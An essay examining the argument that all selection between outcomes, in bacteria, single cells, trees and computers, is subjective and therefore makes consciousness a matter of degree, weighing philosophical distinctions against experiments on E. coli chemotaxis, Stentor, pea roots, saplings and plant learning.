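# Whether all decision-making, in cells, trees and computers, involves subjectivity, and whether that makes consciousness a matter of degree

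## The argument and the terms it depends on

Bacteria swim towards food and away from poisons. Trees open their buds in one week of spring rather than another, and a computer program takes one branch of its code or the other depending on the data in memory. Some philosophers and biologists hold that anything that selects between outcomes in this way does so from its own perspective, and that having a perspective is already a slight form of consciousness. On this view, simple systems have a little consciousness and complicated systems have more, so there is no point between microbes and people at which it begins.

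Panpsychism, a related view, holds that everything has felt experience, or that the basic constituents of everything do. It has had defenders since the ancient Greeks. Biopsychism is the narrower view that all living things, and only living things, have felt experience.

Evolution is a large part of why people take such views seriously now. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, starts from the fact that sensing, nervous systems and behaviour evolved slowly. If materialism is true, he reasons, felt experience must also have arisen slowly, with stages at which it was partly present and partly absent. A sudden start to experience would look like dualism, the doctrine that mind is something over and above the physical, unless the biology also changed abruptly, as water does when it freezes. But sponges, plants, fungi and single cells also sense things and respond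 to them, which raises the question of whether they are all conscious to some degree. Godfrey-Smith thinks a gradualist can say no. The argument for saying yes goes roughly as follows.

### The four steps

A selection is a process in which a system could produce any of several outcomes and its own state helps determine which one occurs. For the system to count as able to produce another outcome, it is enough that it would have done so in a different state; neither free will nor chance is required. A decision is a selection that draws on information about the situation. It need not involve deliberation or awareness.

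1. Organisms and computers select between outcomes.
2. Each selection depends on the selector's own state and standards, so it is subjective.
3. What is subjective is in some measure felt.
4. Selection runs from simple to complex without a gap.

The first conclusion is that feeling has no lower limit. The other is that systems differ in consciousness only by degree.

This argument is a reconstruction from several authors, few of whom would accept all of it. Tomasik (2014), in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, defends the version that covers all computation, and he counts every physical process as computation. Reber, Miller and colleagues, in *The CBC theory and its entailments*, defend a cellular theory that covers all living things and nothing else, and they give decision-making in bacteria as one of their grounds for it.

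One can accept any of the steps and reject the next. Someone might grant that a thermostat selects but deny that the standard is its own, since the householder chose the temperature. One can also reject the step from perspective to feeling. Godfrey-Smith reports the philosopher Peter Carruthers's view that one kind of point of view is only an incomplete take on the world, and that both conscious and unconscious perception have it. If so, a bacterium could have a point of view and feel nothing. Reber and his co-authors link selection with feeling in living things, but their theory puts a boundary at the origin of life, so they cannot accept an unbroken series that extends into lifeless matter.

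Godfrey-Smith accepts a gradual series but resists the conclusion. He points out that recognizing height as a graded property does not make more people tall. The features that experience depends on, with candidates including working memory and a "global workspace" that makes information available across the brain, might also have evolved gradually but late. In that case, experience would have built up slowly within a few branches of the animal kingdom, long after bacteria and plants.

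The claim about degrees needs more than the four steps provide. Even if everything that selects feels something, all selectors might feel to the same extent, or their experiences might vary along so many dimensions that no single scale ranks them. To conclude that systems differ only by degree, a defender has to add that feeling increases as selection becomes more complex, and that nothing else about consciousness separates one system from another. Having more or less of a property also differs from being a borderline case of having it. Lee observes in *The Light & the Room* that some things have more mass than others, but whether a thing has mass at all is never a matter of degree.

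### Experience, access, awareness and sentience

Consciousness here means felt experience, which philosophers now call phenomenal consciousness. *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel, 1974) gives the standard definition: a creature is conscious exactly when "there is something that it is like to be that organism", and this must be something *for the organism*. Nagel explains in a note that he means how it is for the subject himself, not what the experience resembles. A bat, for example, finds its way by sonar. Humans can study its ears and brain in any detail, and can imagine hanging upside down in an attic, but this tells them only what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does.

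Nagel deliberately leaves behaviour and function out of his definition. He argues that one could ascribe all the same functional states to robots that behaved like people but experienced nothing. He concedes that such robots may be impossible, since perhaps anything complex enough to behave like a person would have experiences. But that would be a fact about the world, which nobody could discover just by analysing the concept of experience. The first two steps of the argument describe what a system does and what that depends on. If Nagel is right, no such description contains feeling as part of its meaning, so adding feeling in the third step requires a separate reason. Nagel thought that experience occurs at many levels of animal life, but that we cannot be sure of it in the simpler organisms.

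Phenomenal consciousness is easily confused with other things that are also called consciousness. Lee distinguishes it from wakefulness, responsiveness to the environment and self-awareness. A person who is dreaming, paralysed or dazed may lack one of these, and there may still be some way it feels to be that person. The distinction from responsiveness matters most here, because most of the evidence about cells and trees is evidence of responsiveness.

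Block (1995) made the best-known attempt to separate the meanings, in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. He calls consciousness a "mongrel concept" and distinguishes two concepts within it. Phenomenal consciousness is experience. He says he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to it with examples, such as seeing, smelling and being in pain. Access consciousness depends on what a state does in a system. A state is access-conscious if its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of both action and speech. The speech condition is not necessary, because Block wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

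An example from the same paper shows how one might occur without the other. You are deep in conversation, and at noon you realise that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. On Block's reading, you were experiencing the noise all along, but it became available for you to think and talk about only at noon. Not everybody accepts this reading, since the experience itself could also have begun at noon.

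Block complains that people prove something about access and then draw a conclusion about experience. He compares them with Florentine experimenters of the seventeenth century, who used a single word for heat and temperature. Source A came out hotter than source B when they tested whether each could melt paraffin, but B came out hotter when they measured how much ice each could melt in a given time. The argument from selection is open to the same objection, because its evidence is about how information guides behaviour and its conclusion is about feeling. The evidence may not even establish access, since Block's standard requires reasoning and rational control, and a bacterium's response to sugar would hardly meet it.

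Awareness is a system's access to its own states, such that it can report them, reason from them or represent itself as having them. It overlaps with Block's access consciousness and adds the case in which a system represents itself as being in some state. Writers often use "awareness" and "experience" interchangeably, which assumes without argument that there can be no experience without awareness. Block finds this habit in the philosopher John Searle, who explained consciousness as "subjective states of awareness or sentience". Block objects that such a definition refers to too many things at once.

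Sentience is the capacity for felt experience, especially pleasant or unpleasant experience. Godfrey-Smith uses the word more broadly, counting an organism as sentient if it can have any felt experience, even without pleasure or pain. Reber and colleagues treat "sentience", "cognition" and related terms as loose synonyms. They consider this an advantage because they think much of the resistance to bacterial minds is a disagreement over labels. But if "cognition" and "sentience" mean nearly the same thing, an experiment showing that a bacterium learns also counts as showing that it feels, without any argument for the step from learning to feeling, which is the one that most needs defending.

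### "The tree's choice is subjective"

The word "subjective" causes the most difficulty. Suppose a deer bites a bud off a young maple. The sapling can put its resources mainly into regrowth or mainly into chemical defence, and it puts them mainly into defence. Is the tree's choice subjective?

If "subjective" means that the outcome depends on the system's own state, then decision-making plainly involves subjectivity. The sapling's reserves and hormones help determine what it does, and another sapling in the same spot might have done something else. But this is a very weak property. A mousetrap has it too, because it snaps only if its spring is under tension.

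"Subjective" can also mean that the tree has a point of view, in that the situation bears on its own state and needs in a particular way, whether or not it feels anything. On this reading the sentence is probably still true. Losing the bud is bad for this sapling but may be good for the seedling in its shade. The mousetrap has no point of view in this sense, because it has no needs.

The sentence might instead mean that the tree feels something as it responds. That is true only if there is something it is like to be the tree, which its hormones and needs don't establish. Lee lists plants, along with tables and corporations, among the things most people think aren't conscious, but Reber and his co-authors think most people are wrong about plants.

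The second step of the argument is easy to grant if "subjective" means dependent on the system's own state, and fairly easy if it means having a point of view. The third step is trivially true if "subjective" means felt. But an argument that uses a weaker meaning in the second step and the felt meaning in the third proves nothing, and the vocabulary makes the switch hard to notice. Lee uses "subjective point of view" to mean that there is something it is like to be the entity, while Carruthers uses "point of view" for something that unconscious perception also has. Nagel does connect the two, writing that every subjective phenomenon is essentially connected with a single point of view. His claim is that experience requires a point of view, but the argument needs the converse, that wherever there is a point of view there is experience.

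A defender can answer that the converse is a serious hypothesis, not a play on words. Godfrey-Smith describes an older tradition in the philosophy of mind that holds that experience is simply what it feels like to be a system that perceives, remembers and acts. If that is right, some form of experience comes automatically with sensing and controlling behaviour. The tradition lost ground around the turn of the century because experiments seemed to show that people do a good deal of sensing and processing without any experience of it. The argument depends in large part on whether those experiments have been interpreted correctly.

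### Four cases

Any account of selection and feeling should have something definite to say about the following systems.

The first is a household thermostat, which switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature and off when it is warm enough. It selects, and because it uses information about the room, it also decides, in the thin sense of the word. But it has no needs, and someone else supplied its standard.

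A bacterium swims towards nutrients and away from harmful chemicals. Unlike the thermostat, it keeps itself alive, so its selections affect whether it survives. It has no nervous system, and biologists and philosophers disagree about whether what it does counts as cognition. *Individuality, subjectivity, and minimal cognition* discusses several attempts to distinguish the simplest cognition from mere metabolism.

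The maple sapling also lacks neurons, but it is made of many cells, each of which responds to its own surroundings. When "the tree" responds to a bite, it is therefore less clear than with the bacterium what is making the selection.

The last case is a person who is conscious beyond reasonable doubt. Damage to his primary visual cortex has left part of his visual field blind. When an experimenter flashes a vertical line there and asks what he saw, he says he saw nothing. But when pressed to guess whether such lines are vertical or horizontal, he is right far more often than he would be by chance. Block describes how some patients with this condition, called blindsight, can also shape their hands correctly to grasp an object they say they cannot see. Only some patients can do these things, and they never do them as well as people with normal sight.

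A person with blindsight makes a selection using information in his own brain, yet he reports having no visual experience of the line. If his account is correct, a selection can depend on the system's own state without being felt, even in a creature that feels a great deal. A defender could reply that the patient may have a faint experience he cannot report, or that some part of his brain may have an experience that he, the whole person, does not share. Block accepts the patient's account for the purpose of his argument but allows that it could be mistaken.

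The patient seems to lack both experience of the line and access to it, since he cannot use the information in reasoning until he has heard his own guess. This makes it hard to tell which loss explains what he cannot do. To separate them, Block imagines a "superblindsight" patient who has trained himself to guess unprompted, so that knowledge of the line comes to mind while he still sees nothing there. Block knew of no clear case of this.

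## How bacteria, single cells and trees select between outcomes

Biologists can observe organisms selecting between outcomes and sometimes know the chemistry behind it, so this is the easiest part of the argument to check. For each organism, it helps to ask which outcomes are open to it, what information affects the result, what it has stored from earlier, and whether a known chemical pathway explains its behavior. These answers don't settle whether the organism feels anything.

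### Running and tumbling in *E. coli*

Chemotaxis is movement guided by chemicals. *Mechanisms of E. coli chemotaxis signaling pathways* calls the pathways that control it the best-understood signalling systems in biology, after more than half a century of work, mostly on the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

*E. coli* swims by rotating several thin filaments called flagella. When the motors at their base turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle that pushes the cell forwards in a "run". When the motors turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles on the spot, which leaves it pointing in a new, largely random direction. In a uniform liquid, a run lasts about a second on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second, and the cell wanders with no overall direction.

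When there is food on one side, the cell's wandering drifts towards it. *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* describes the result as a random walk biased towards attractants, such as nutrients, and away from repellents. The bias arises because a cell tumbles less often when it swims into richer liquid, so its runs in good directions last longer than its runs in bad ones, even though it never steers towards the food.

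Chemical concentration hardly differs between the front and back of a bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, so the bacterium has to rely on changes over time as it swims. *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* (2025) divides the machinery for this into a fast sensing module and a slower adaptation module.

The quick part starts at the receptors, proteins that span the cell's membrane. Inside the cell, a linker protein connects them to CheA, a kinase (an enzyme that transfers phosphate groups). CheA attaches a phosphate to itself, then passes it to a small protein called CheY. CheY drifts to the motors and, while it carries the phosphate, makes them more likely to switch to clockwise rotation, which makes the cell tumble. Another enzyme, CheZ, keeps removing the phosphate from CheY, so the signal fades unless CheA renews it.

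When an attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, so less CheY carries phosphate, the motors keep turning counterclockwise, and the run continues. A repellent has the opposite effect. According to *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, the system can respond when the share of occupied receptors changes by only about one part in a thousand.

A slower process called methylation keeps a cell from swimming straight through a rich patch. With the quick part alone, the cell would hardly tumble there, because its receptors would stay full. An enzyme called CheR adds small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, which makes them more likely to keep CheA active. Another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags once CheA has given it a phosphate. So when an attractant quiets CheA, CheB slows down as well and the tags build up. CheA then returns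 to its earlier level of activity even though the attractant is still there. This takes a few seconds after a small change in concentration and longer after a large one.

A simplified equation shows why the cell returns to the same level. Let *a* be the fraction of receptors that are active and *m* the average number of tags on a receptor. Suppose that CheR adds tags only to inactive receptors, at a rate *R*, and that CheB removes them only from active ones, at a rate *B*. Then:

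rate of change of *m* = *R*(1 − *a*) − *Ba*

The number of tags stops changing when *a* = *R*/(*R* + *B*). This value doesn't depend on the concentration of the attractant, so the cell eventually tumbles at the same rate in low concentrations as in high ones. The number of tags, *m*, rises with the concentration, because it takes more tags to offset more attractant. The tags therefore record how much attractant there was a few seconds ago, and the activity of the receptors depends on how current binding compares with that record. *Chemotactic Response and Adaptation Dynamics in Escherichia coli* treats adaptation as the cell's memory of earlier conditions, which the cell loses sooner if it adapts faster.

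### One cell in a sugar gradient

Suppose a cell is swimming to the right in a drop of liquid that has more sugar on the left. It travels more than ten times its own length in a second. Sugar gets scarcer along the way, so the cell's receptors bind less of it than their tags would offset. CheA therefore becomes a little more active than usual, so more CheY reaches the motors with a phosphate attached, and the run ends after the usual one second or slightly sooner.

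The cell tumbles for a tenth of a second and then, by chance, sets off to the left. Its receptors now fill up faster than CheR can add tags to them, so CheA's activity stays low and the run lasts perhaps two or three seconds. The sugar only makes tumbling less likely, so the run still ends in a tumble, and the next run may well go the wrong way. But over a minute or so, the longer runs to the left move the cell in that direction overall. Where the sugar levels off, the tagging catches up and the cell goes back to tumbling at its ordinary rate.

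Two cells can pass the same point after one has come from a poorer part of the drop and the other from a richer part. The sugar around them is identical, but they carry different numbers of tags, so the first will probably keep running and the second will probably tumble soon. This is selection in the sense required for the argument, because the outcome depends partly on the cell's own state. It is also a decision in the thin sense, because that state carries information about the sugar. But the cell's chemistry determines only whether it keeps going or stops, and its next direction is random.

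Chemistry explains almost all of the behaviour. Some details of how adaptation unfolds over time have been harder to work out than the basic pathway, but we don't need anything beyond chemistry to explain why the cell ends up near the sugar. Critics of cell consciousness use this kind of explanation, including Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020) in *Debunking a myth*. Whether a complete mechanism counts against feeling is a separate question.

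### The avoidance responses of *Stentor*

*Stentor roeseli* is also a single cell, but it has a larger repertoire of responses. The trumpet-shaped cell anchors itself to algae with a holdfast of mucus and draws in food by beating its cilia, the fine hairs around its mouth. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described what happens when something irritating keeps arriving with the food. The cell bends away, then alters the beat of its cilia, then contracts onto its holdfast, and finally lets go and swims off.

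Jennings was arguing against the physiologist Jacques Loeb. According to *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Loeb and his students explained many movements of simple organisms as tropisms, meaning reactions to a force that acts unevenly on the body, such as light from one side. Tropisms don't easily explain why a cell would respond to the same irritation first in one way and later in another. But in 1967 two researchers reported that they could not reproduce Jennings's result, and it fell into disrepute.

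Researchers trying to repeat Jennings's experiment could not obtain *S. roeseli*, so they used *Stentor coeruleus*, which prefers to swim and swam away as soon as they applied the irritant. In *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019) used *S. roeseli* that their supplier had collected from a pond in England. They put each cell under a microscope, placed a fine glass needle near its mouth and released pulses of tiny plastic beads. Carmine powder, the irritant Jennings had used, rarely had any effect in their experiments. The liquid that carried the beads also contained sodium azide, which is poisonous.

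The cells varied widely, and few went through the whole sequence. One contracted twenty times after a single pulse. But the order of responses was far from random. All 44 cells that let go had contracted first. Of the 44 cells that contracted and also bent or altered their cilia, 40 did the milder response first, compared with about 22 expected by chance. Before any stimulation, only 10 of 70 cells had shown any of the four responses.

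The final choice, whether to stay attached or let go after a contraction, followed a different pattern. The proportion of cells still attached after *k* contractions fell roughly as e^(−0.689*k*). Since e^(−0.689) is almost exactly one half, the data fit a process in which half of the remaining cells let go after each contraction. In such a process, a cell that has contracted five times is no more likely to let go after the next contraction than one that has just contracted for the first time.

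*Stentor* may therefore store nothing when it chooses between staying and leaving. The order of the earlier responses looks more like evidence of storage, and Dexter and colleagues describe it as sequential decision-making, in which the organism "changes its mind" when the same stimulation continues. But their design makes storage hard to establish. They gave each pulse when the cell seemed to have settled down again, not on a fixed schedule, and they concede that a cell could have been reacting to azide building up over several pulses, which would have made the stimulus stronger. If bending takes less irritation than contracting, much of the order would then appear even if the cell retained no trace of earlier pulses.

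The evidence that *Stentor* selects between responses is stronger. The experimenters once hit two cells with the same pulse and got different responses. The cells' positions may have contributed, but differences between the cells themselves are probably part of the explanation.

Habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated, harmless stimulus, is better evidence of storage. *Stentor* cells gradually stop contracting when something harmless keeps jolting them. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* reports that the slime mould *Physarum*, also a single cell, can learn to ignore a chemical it would normally avoid, and can pass the learned response to another cell by fusing with it. This kind of learning can work with little machinery. *Engineering Basal Cognition*, from February 2026, is about minimal genetic circuits for habituation and for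 sensitization, in which a response grows stronger with repetition.

No known chemical pathway explains the order of *Stentor*'s avoidance responses. Dexter and colleagues think the mechanism is most likely to be found in the cell's outer membrane and the scaffolding beneath it. The membrane has channels that open in response to touch or voltage and can produce electrical pulses similar to those of neurons. It is also not known how the cell chooses between two responses with nearly equal probability.

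### Pea roots between two pots

A plant cannot move away from a bad place, so it mostly selects where and how to grow. Botanists study this with "split-root" plants. They remove the tip of a seedling's main root, let two equal roots grow in its place, and put each in its own pot. The seedling then has one shoot and two supplies of nutrients, and the amount of root in each pot shows how it has divided its root growth.

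*The Effects of Nutrient Dynamics on Root Patch Choice* describes an experiment of this kind with 360 pea plants. The pots received a steady low, medium or high concentration of fertiliser (0.025, 0.125 or 0.225 grams per litre), or a concentration that rose from the lowest value to the highest or fell by the same amount. The experiment tested 15 pairings of these supplies, with 24 plants for each. *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence* summarises the finding that peas grew more roots where nutrients were currently scarcer but increasing than where they were more plentiful but constant. As with *E. coli*, the direction of change affected the outcome, though over a far longer period.

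Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016), in *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity*, studied variability instead. In their main comparison, both pots provided the same amount of nutrients on average, but one supply was constant and the other varied. They based their prediction on risk sensitivity theory, which biologists developed for animals. For example, a small bird might need ten seeds to survive the night. If one feeder always gives eight seeds and another gives either four or twelve with equal probability, the averages are the same, but the bird can survive only if it chooses the variable feeder. If the constant feeder gives twelve and the variable one gives eight or sixteen, the bird should choose the constant one.

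As predicted, the peas grew more roots in the variable pot when the average nutrient level was low, and more in the constant pot when it was high. The University of Oxford's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to 'gamble'* announced the finding in terms that suggest the plants weigh up odds. Dener and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself, noting that nitrogen affects growth non-linearly, in both the individual root and the whole plant, and that this could explain some of the pattern without any mechanism that evolved to deal with variability.

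Made-up numbers show how that might work. Suppose that when nitrogen is scarce, a root grows by 0, 1 or 4 units when it gets 0, 1 or 2 units of nitrogen. A constant supply of 1 produces 1 unit of growth per period, while a supply that alternates between 0 and 2 produces an average of 2, so the variable pot ends up with more root. When nitrogen is plentiful, each extra unit adds less growth than the one before. If supplies of 8, 10 and 12 produce growth of 10, 12 and 13, a constant supply of 10 produces 12 units, while a supply that alternates between 8 and 12 produces an average of 11.5. The preference has reversed, although each root responded only to the nitrogen it was getting at the time.

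The plants clearly select, since they could grow roots in either pot and their growth depends on both the soil and their own condition. It is less clear whether they register variability in the nitrogen supply or only the current amount. If they register only the current amount, they would not need to store anything about past supplies, except in the sense that roots stay where they have grown. The experiment measured how the plants allocated root growth, which is not enough to identify the pathway.

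### Saplings and deer saliva

Ohse, Hammerbacher and colleagues (2017), in *Salivary cues*, tested whether young trees respond to a deer or only to the damage it does. They chose 120 wild sycamore maple and European beech saplings with no signs of earlier browsing in a floodplain forest near Leipzig. They left one group alone. They clipped buds or leaves from a second group and put a drop of water on each cut. They clipped the same amount from a third group but used roe deer saliva instead of water. Either two hours or two days later, they collected buds or leaves from below the cuts and measured hormones and defensive compounds.

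Clipping alone raised levels of jasmonates, hormones that plants produce when wounded. Two jasmonates rose roughly threefold and sevenfold in maple buds, and up to tenfold in beech leaves. Adding saliva did not raise them further, but it seemed to affect other compounds. After clipping with saliva, beech leaves showed a threefold rise in salicylic acid, a hormone mainly involved in defence against disease, and beech buds showed a rise in cytokinins, which promote growth. In maple leaves, the same treatment was followed by a doubling of flavonols and of the most abundant hydrolysable tannins, both of which plants can use in defence.

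These results are weaker than they appear. Each combination of species, season, treatment and time had only five saplings, and the researchers measured many compounds, so a few differences would be likely by chance. For most of the effects attributed to saliva, the saplings given saliva differed significantly from untouched ones but not from those clipped and given water. The clearest exception is the flavonols in maple leaves, where the saliva group differed from both other groups. This makes it plausible that the trees detect something in saliva, but the result would be more convincing if it were repeated in a larger sample.

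It is also uncertain whether the response helps the tree. In feeding trials, roe deer avoided food with high levels of hydrolysable tannin but preferred a moderate amount to none, so a maple that produces somewhat more of it may not deter them. Beech relies more on condensed tannins, which deer do avoid. Its levels of these stayed the same in every treatment, so it seems to maintain this defence all the time.

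The sapling selects a mixture of hormones and defensive compounds, and through these a balance between defence and regrowth. The mixture depends on the season as well as the species. Clipping maple buds in April raised cytokinins, which probably prepares side buds to replace the lost one. The information comes from the wound and, if the result holds, from an unidentified substance in the saliva. Most of the hormonal changes were gone after two days, but how long the changes in defensive compounds last is unknown.

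The pathway is partly known. Jasmonates trigger the production of defensive compounds in many plants. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, a review from September 2026, describes how an injury can set off defences in distant parts of thale cress, a small weed that botanists use as a model. In this plant, glutamate acts as a wound signal, and certain channels convert it into a wave of calcium that travels to other organs. The step at which saliva enters the process in the saplings is still unknown.

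### The dispute over learning in peas

Evolution could have built in the responses in all these cases. Learning by association would be different, because the organism would have to link two events during its own life. The standard example is Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a sound after it had repeatedly come before food. Until 2016 there was little reason to think plants could do this. *Debunking a myth* cites a review of earlier attempts to show it, most of them from the 1960s. The review found mixed results and no successful replication of the positive ones.

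Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, put pea seedlings at the bottom of Y-shaped tubes in the dark. Peas grow towards blue light, so the light took the place of the food, and a small fan took the place of the sound. Three times a day for three days, the fan blew alone for an hour, the fan and light ran together for half an hour, and the light shone alone for another half hour. The fan and the light were always in the same arm of the tube for some seedlings and always in opposite arms for others. The light moved between the arms from session to session, so that neither arm was reliably lit.

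On the fourth day, as the seedlings reached the fork, the researchers switched on only the fan. They placed it so that a seedling that had learned where light would appear relative to the fan had to grow away from the arm where it had last received light. All 19 seedlings that got no fan that day grew towards the arm where they had last received light. Among the 26 that got the fan, 62 per cent of those trained with fan and light in the same arm grew towards the fan, and 69 per cent of those trained with them in opposite arms grew away from it. A further experiment with 83 seedlings found the effect only when the seedlings were trained during their daytime.

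The result is impressive compared with the control plants, which all grew towards the last light, but less so compared with chance. The percentages correspond to 8 and 9 seedlings in groups of 13, or 17 out of 26 altogether, and 26 tosses of a fair coin would produce at least 17 heads about one time in twelve. So the plants might have learned nothing from the fan. It might merely have disrupted their usual growth towards the last light, leaving them to grow in either direction at random. A pilot test had shown that the fan neither attracted nor repelled seedlings with light on both sides, but that does not rule out disruption.

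Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, raised this possibility and repeated the experiment with more plants. An observer who took no other part in the experiment scored the results without knowing how any seedling had been trained. Markel discarded about 40 per cent of the 480 seedlings because they grew too fast or too slowly to choose an arm on the day of the test. Among the rest, the fan made no significant difference, whether seedlings had been trained with fan and light together (61, against 60 controls) or apart (42, against 40 controls).

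But Markel's control plants, unlike the original ones, showed only a slight tendency to grow towards where the light had last been. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, replied that this made the experiment unsuitable as a test, just as Pavlov could not have trained his dogs if food had not made them salivate. They suspected stray light, because Markel had placed the tubes close together in a small growth cabinet, whereas they had spaced theirs out in a dark room. Markel had also used a different variety of pea after failing to get the original one.

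Markel accepted that the weak response to light made learning harder to detect. But in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* (2020), he argued that stray light was a poor explanation, since most of the light reaching each seedling came from inside its own tube and all the lamps were on at the same times. He found the original controls more puzzling than his own, because a lamp near the top of the tube shines mostly from above, and an hour of it, after earlier sessions from the other side, should not reliably determine which way a seedling grows many hours later. Thale cress has barely begun to bend after an hour of light.

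Markel acknowledges that his experiment cannot show that peas are unable to learn, because the stimulus that was supposed to drive the learning hardly worked. But the original finding depends on control plants that behaved with perfect consistency, and an attempt to follow the same procedure did not reproduce that consistency. A convincing repetition would first have to get untrained seedlings to follow the last light reliably, then check whether a fan disrupts this in plants that have never learned to associate it with anything. Until then, associative learning in peas is possible and has some evidence for it. Nobody has identified a pathway that could store such an association in a pea. Gagliano and colleagues suggested lasting changes in how genes are switched on and off, but they did not test this.

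*Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants*, published in September 2025, reports on tomato plants exposed to ultrasound and drought together in a single training period. When only one of the two occurred five days later, the plants' gene activity suggested that they treated it as a sign of the other. The paper presents this as confirmation of the pea result, but an experiment on tomatoes can't settle what happened in the Y-shaped tubes. It does at least come closer to a mechanism, since a stored association might show up in gene activity. But that interpretation depends heavily on whether ultrasound was neutral before the training. If it already puts tomato plants under stress, some of the same genes could respond without the plants having associated it with anything.

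Vishton and Bartosh (2025), in *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, exposed the sensitive plant, which folds and unfolds its leaves daily, to a repeating cycle of two days with light and one without. After some weeks, the plants moved more in the dark hours before a day with light than before a day without it. An internal three-day rhythm could produce the same pattern, so the researchers changed the length of the days. They conclude that the plants' movements depend on how many periods of light there have been and not simply on how much time has passed. If that is right, the plant must store something that works like a position in a sequence, which would be much more than the few seconds of sugar concentration recorded on a bacterium's receptors.

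*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* attributes disputes about plant minds more to interpretation than to evidence. This fits wound signals, where people agree about the calcium wave but disagree about whether to call it cognition. It doesn't fit the peas, where people disagree about whether the effect exists.

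## What makes a selection subjective, and which system it belongs to

Peas select, whether or not they can learn. The argument's second step is that every selection is subjective, because it depends on the selector's own state and standards. This wording combines requirements of very different strength. The weakest is that the outcome depends on the system's own state. A stronger requirement is that the system assess outcomes by a standard of its own, such as staying alive. An even stronger one might be that the system maintain the boundary that makes it a distinct individual.

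### A stone, a thermostat, a bacterium and a sapling

Suppose a stone falls from a cliff and hits a ledge. It bounces left, but with a different shape or spin it would have bounced right, so the outcome depends on the stone's own state. A thermostat's response to a cool room depends on its setting, and often on whether it has already switched the heating on. The stone and the thermostat therefore meet the condition, as do the bacterium and the sapling.

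Almost nothing fails this test. A spot of torchlight moving across a wall might, because its next position depends on the torch and the wall rather than on the spot itself, but it is doubtful that a spot of light is a system. If every selection is subjective in this sense, then nearly every physical process is too, and any reason this gives for thinking that bacteria feel something applies equally to stones.

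The stone has no standard. It doesn't compare one side of the ledge with the other, and neither side is better for it. The thermostat does have a standard, but people gave it that standard. The bacterium didn't choose its standard either, since natural selection shaped its receptors, so the origin of a standard can't be what makes it the system's own. It seems more promising to ask what happens to the system when it fails to meet the standard. A thermostat in a freezing house is usually unharmed, while a bacterium that keeps swimming away from food will starve.

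Even so, a thermostat can meet this test if someone mounts it so close to the boiler that its casing will melt if the heating stays on too long. Its survival then depends on switching the heating off in time, but it would be strange if moving a thermostat across the room gave it a point of view. The thermostat plays no part in making or repairing the casing that its switching protects. By contrast, a bacterium builds its membrane from what it takes in, and the membrane holds together the chemistry that does the building.

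Glasgow's *Minimal Selfhood and the Origins of Consciousness* (2018) bases its idea of a "minimal self" on this kind of difference. He defines a self as something that exists only as long as it keeps acting on itself. It has to maintain itself, reproduce itself, and contain itself within a boundary it makes. A whirlpool maintains itself for a while and a forest fire spreads itself, but neither does all three, so he calls them only self-like. His model of a full self is a free-living cell such as *E. coli*. The reproduction requirement looks too strict, since a mule can't breed but has needs as much as a horse does. The boundary requirement is more useful here because it excludes a thermostat but includes a bacterium.

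The sapling also meets the boundary requirement, since it grows its own bark and its parts depend on one another to stay alive. But each of its cells also makes its own membrane and keeps itself alive, so one tree contains a great many individuals that meet the requirement.

Glasgow doesn't think being a self is enough for consciousness. He describes selfhood as the foundation on which consciousness can appear, and he attributes rudimentary consciousness to some predatory single-celled organisms, such as amoebae, and to some, but not all, of the simpler animals. Even someone who takes the inner life of single cells seriously can therefore treat the third step of the argument as separate from the second.

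### The tick's world and the bacterium's food

*A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, by the biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1934), gave the classic description of an organism with standards of its own. In his best-known example, a female tick waits on a twig until she detects butyric acid, a substance in the sweat of mammals, and then lets go. If she lands on something cold, she has missed her prey and has to climb up again. If she lands on something warm, she finds a patch of skin, pierces it and drinks, then drops to the ground, lays her eggs and dies.

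Hardly anything in a forest except butyric acid and warmth makes a difference to the tick. Uexküll called everything a subject perceives its perception world and everything it does its effect world. Together these form a closed unit, which he called the *Umwelt*, usually translated as "environment". In *The Theory of Meaning*, which appeared in English in 1982, he describes a stone that supports people's feet while it lies in a road and becomes a missile when he picks it up to throw at a dog. Only a detached observer can treat the stone as a neutral object. Any subject that interacts with it gives it a meaning, and Uexküll thought that animals never encounter things as neutral objects.

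This explains well how a situation can bear on one system's needs. It is less clear that the tick assesses anything by whether it helps her stay alive. Once she has pierced the skin, she will drink any liquid of the right temperature, so she doesn't check that it is blood. Ticks have this response because they need food, but the tick's body registers warmth. The same is probably true of most simple organisms. Their needs are their own, but they respond to signs that have usually accompanied meeting those needs in the past.

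Uexküll's language also makes it easy to slide from needs to feelings. Feiten, in *Jakob von Uexküll’s Concept of Umwelt*, points out that the term has two senses and that Uexküll doesn't always make clear which he means. *Umwelt* can mean the factors that an animal can perceive and that matter to it, which a biologist can work out by experiment, or it can mean the world as it appears to the animal. In the passage on the tick, at least, Uexküll keeps to the first sense. He compares the tick with a gourmet who picks the raisins out of a cake, and says he isn't interested in how the raisins taste to the gourmet.

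He also denied that plants have an *Umwelt*. He held that they can't construct one without a nervous system and are simply immersed in their habitat. That would exclude the sapling, but it is hard to see why nerves should matter if an *Umwelt* requires only that some features of the surroundings affect the organism and others don't. Nerves would matter much more if an *Umwelt* is a world of appearances.

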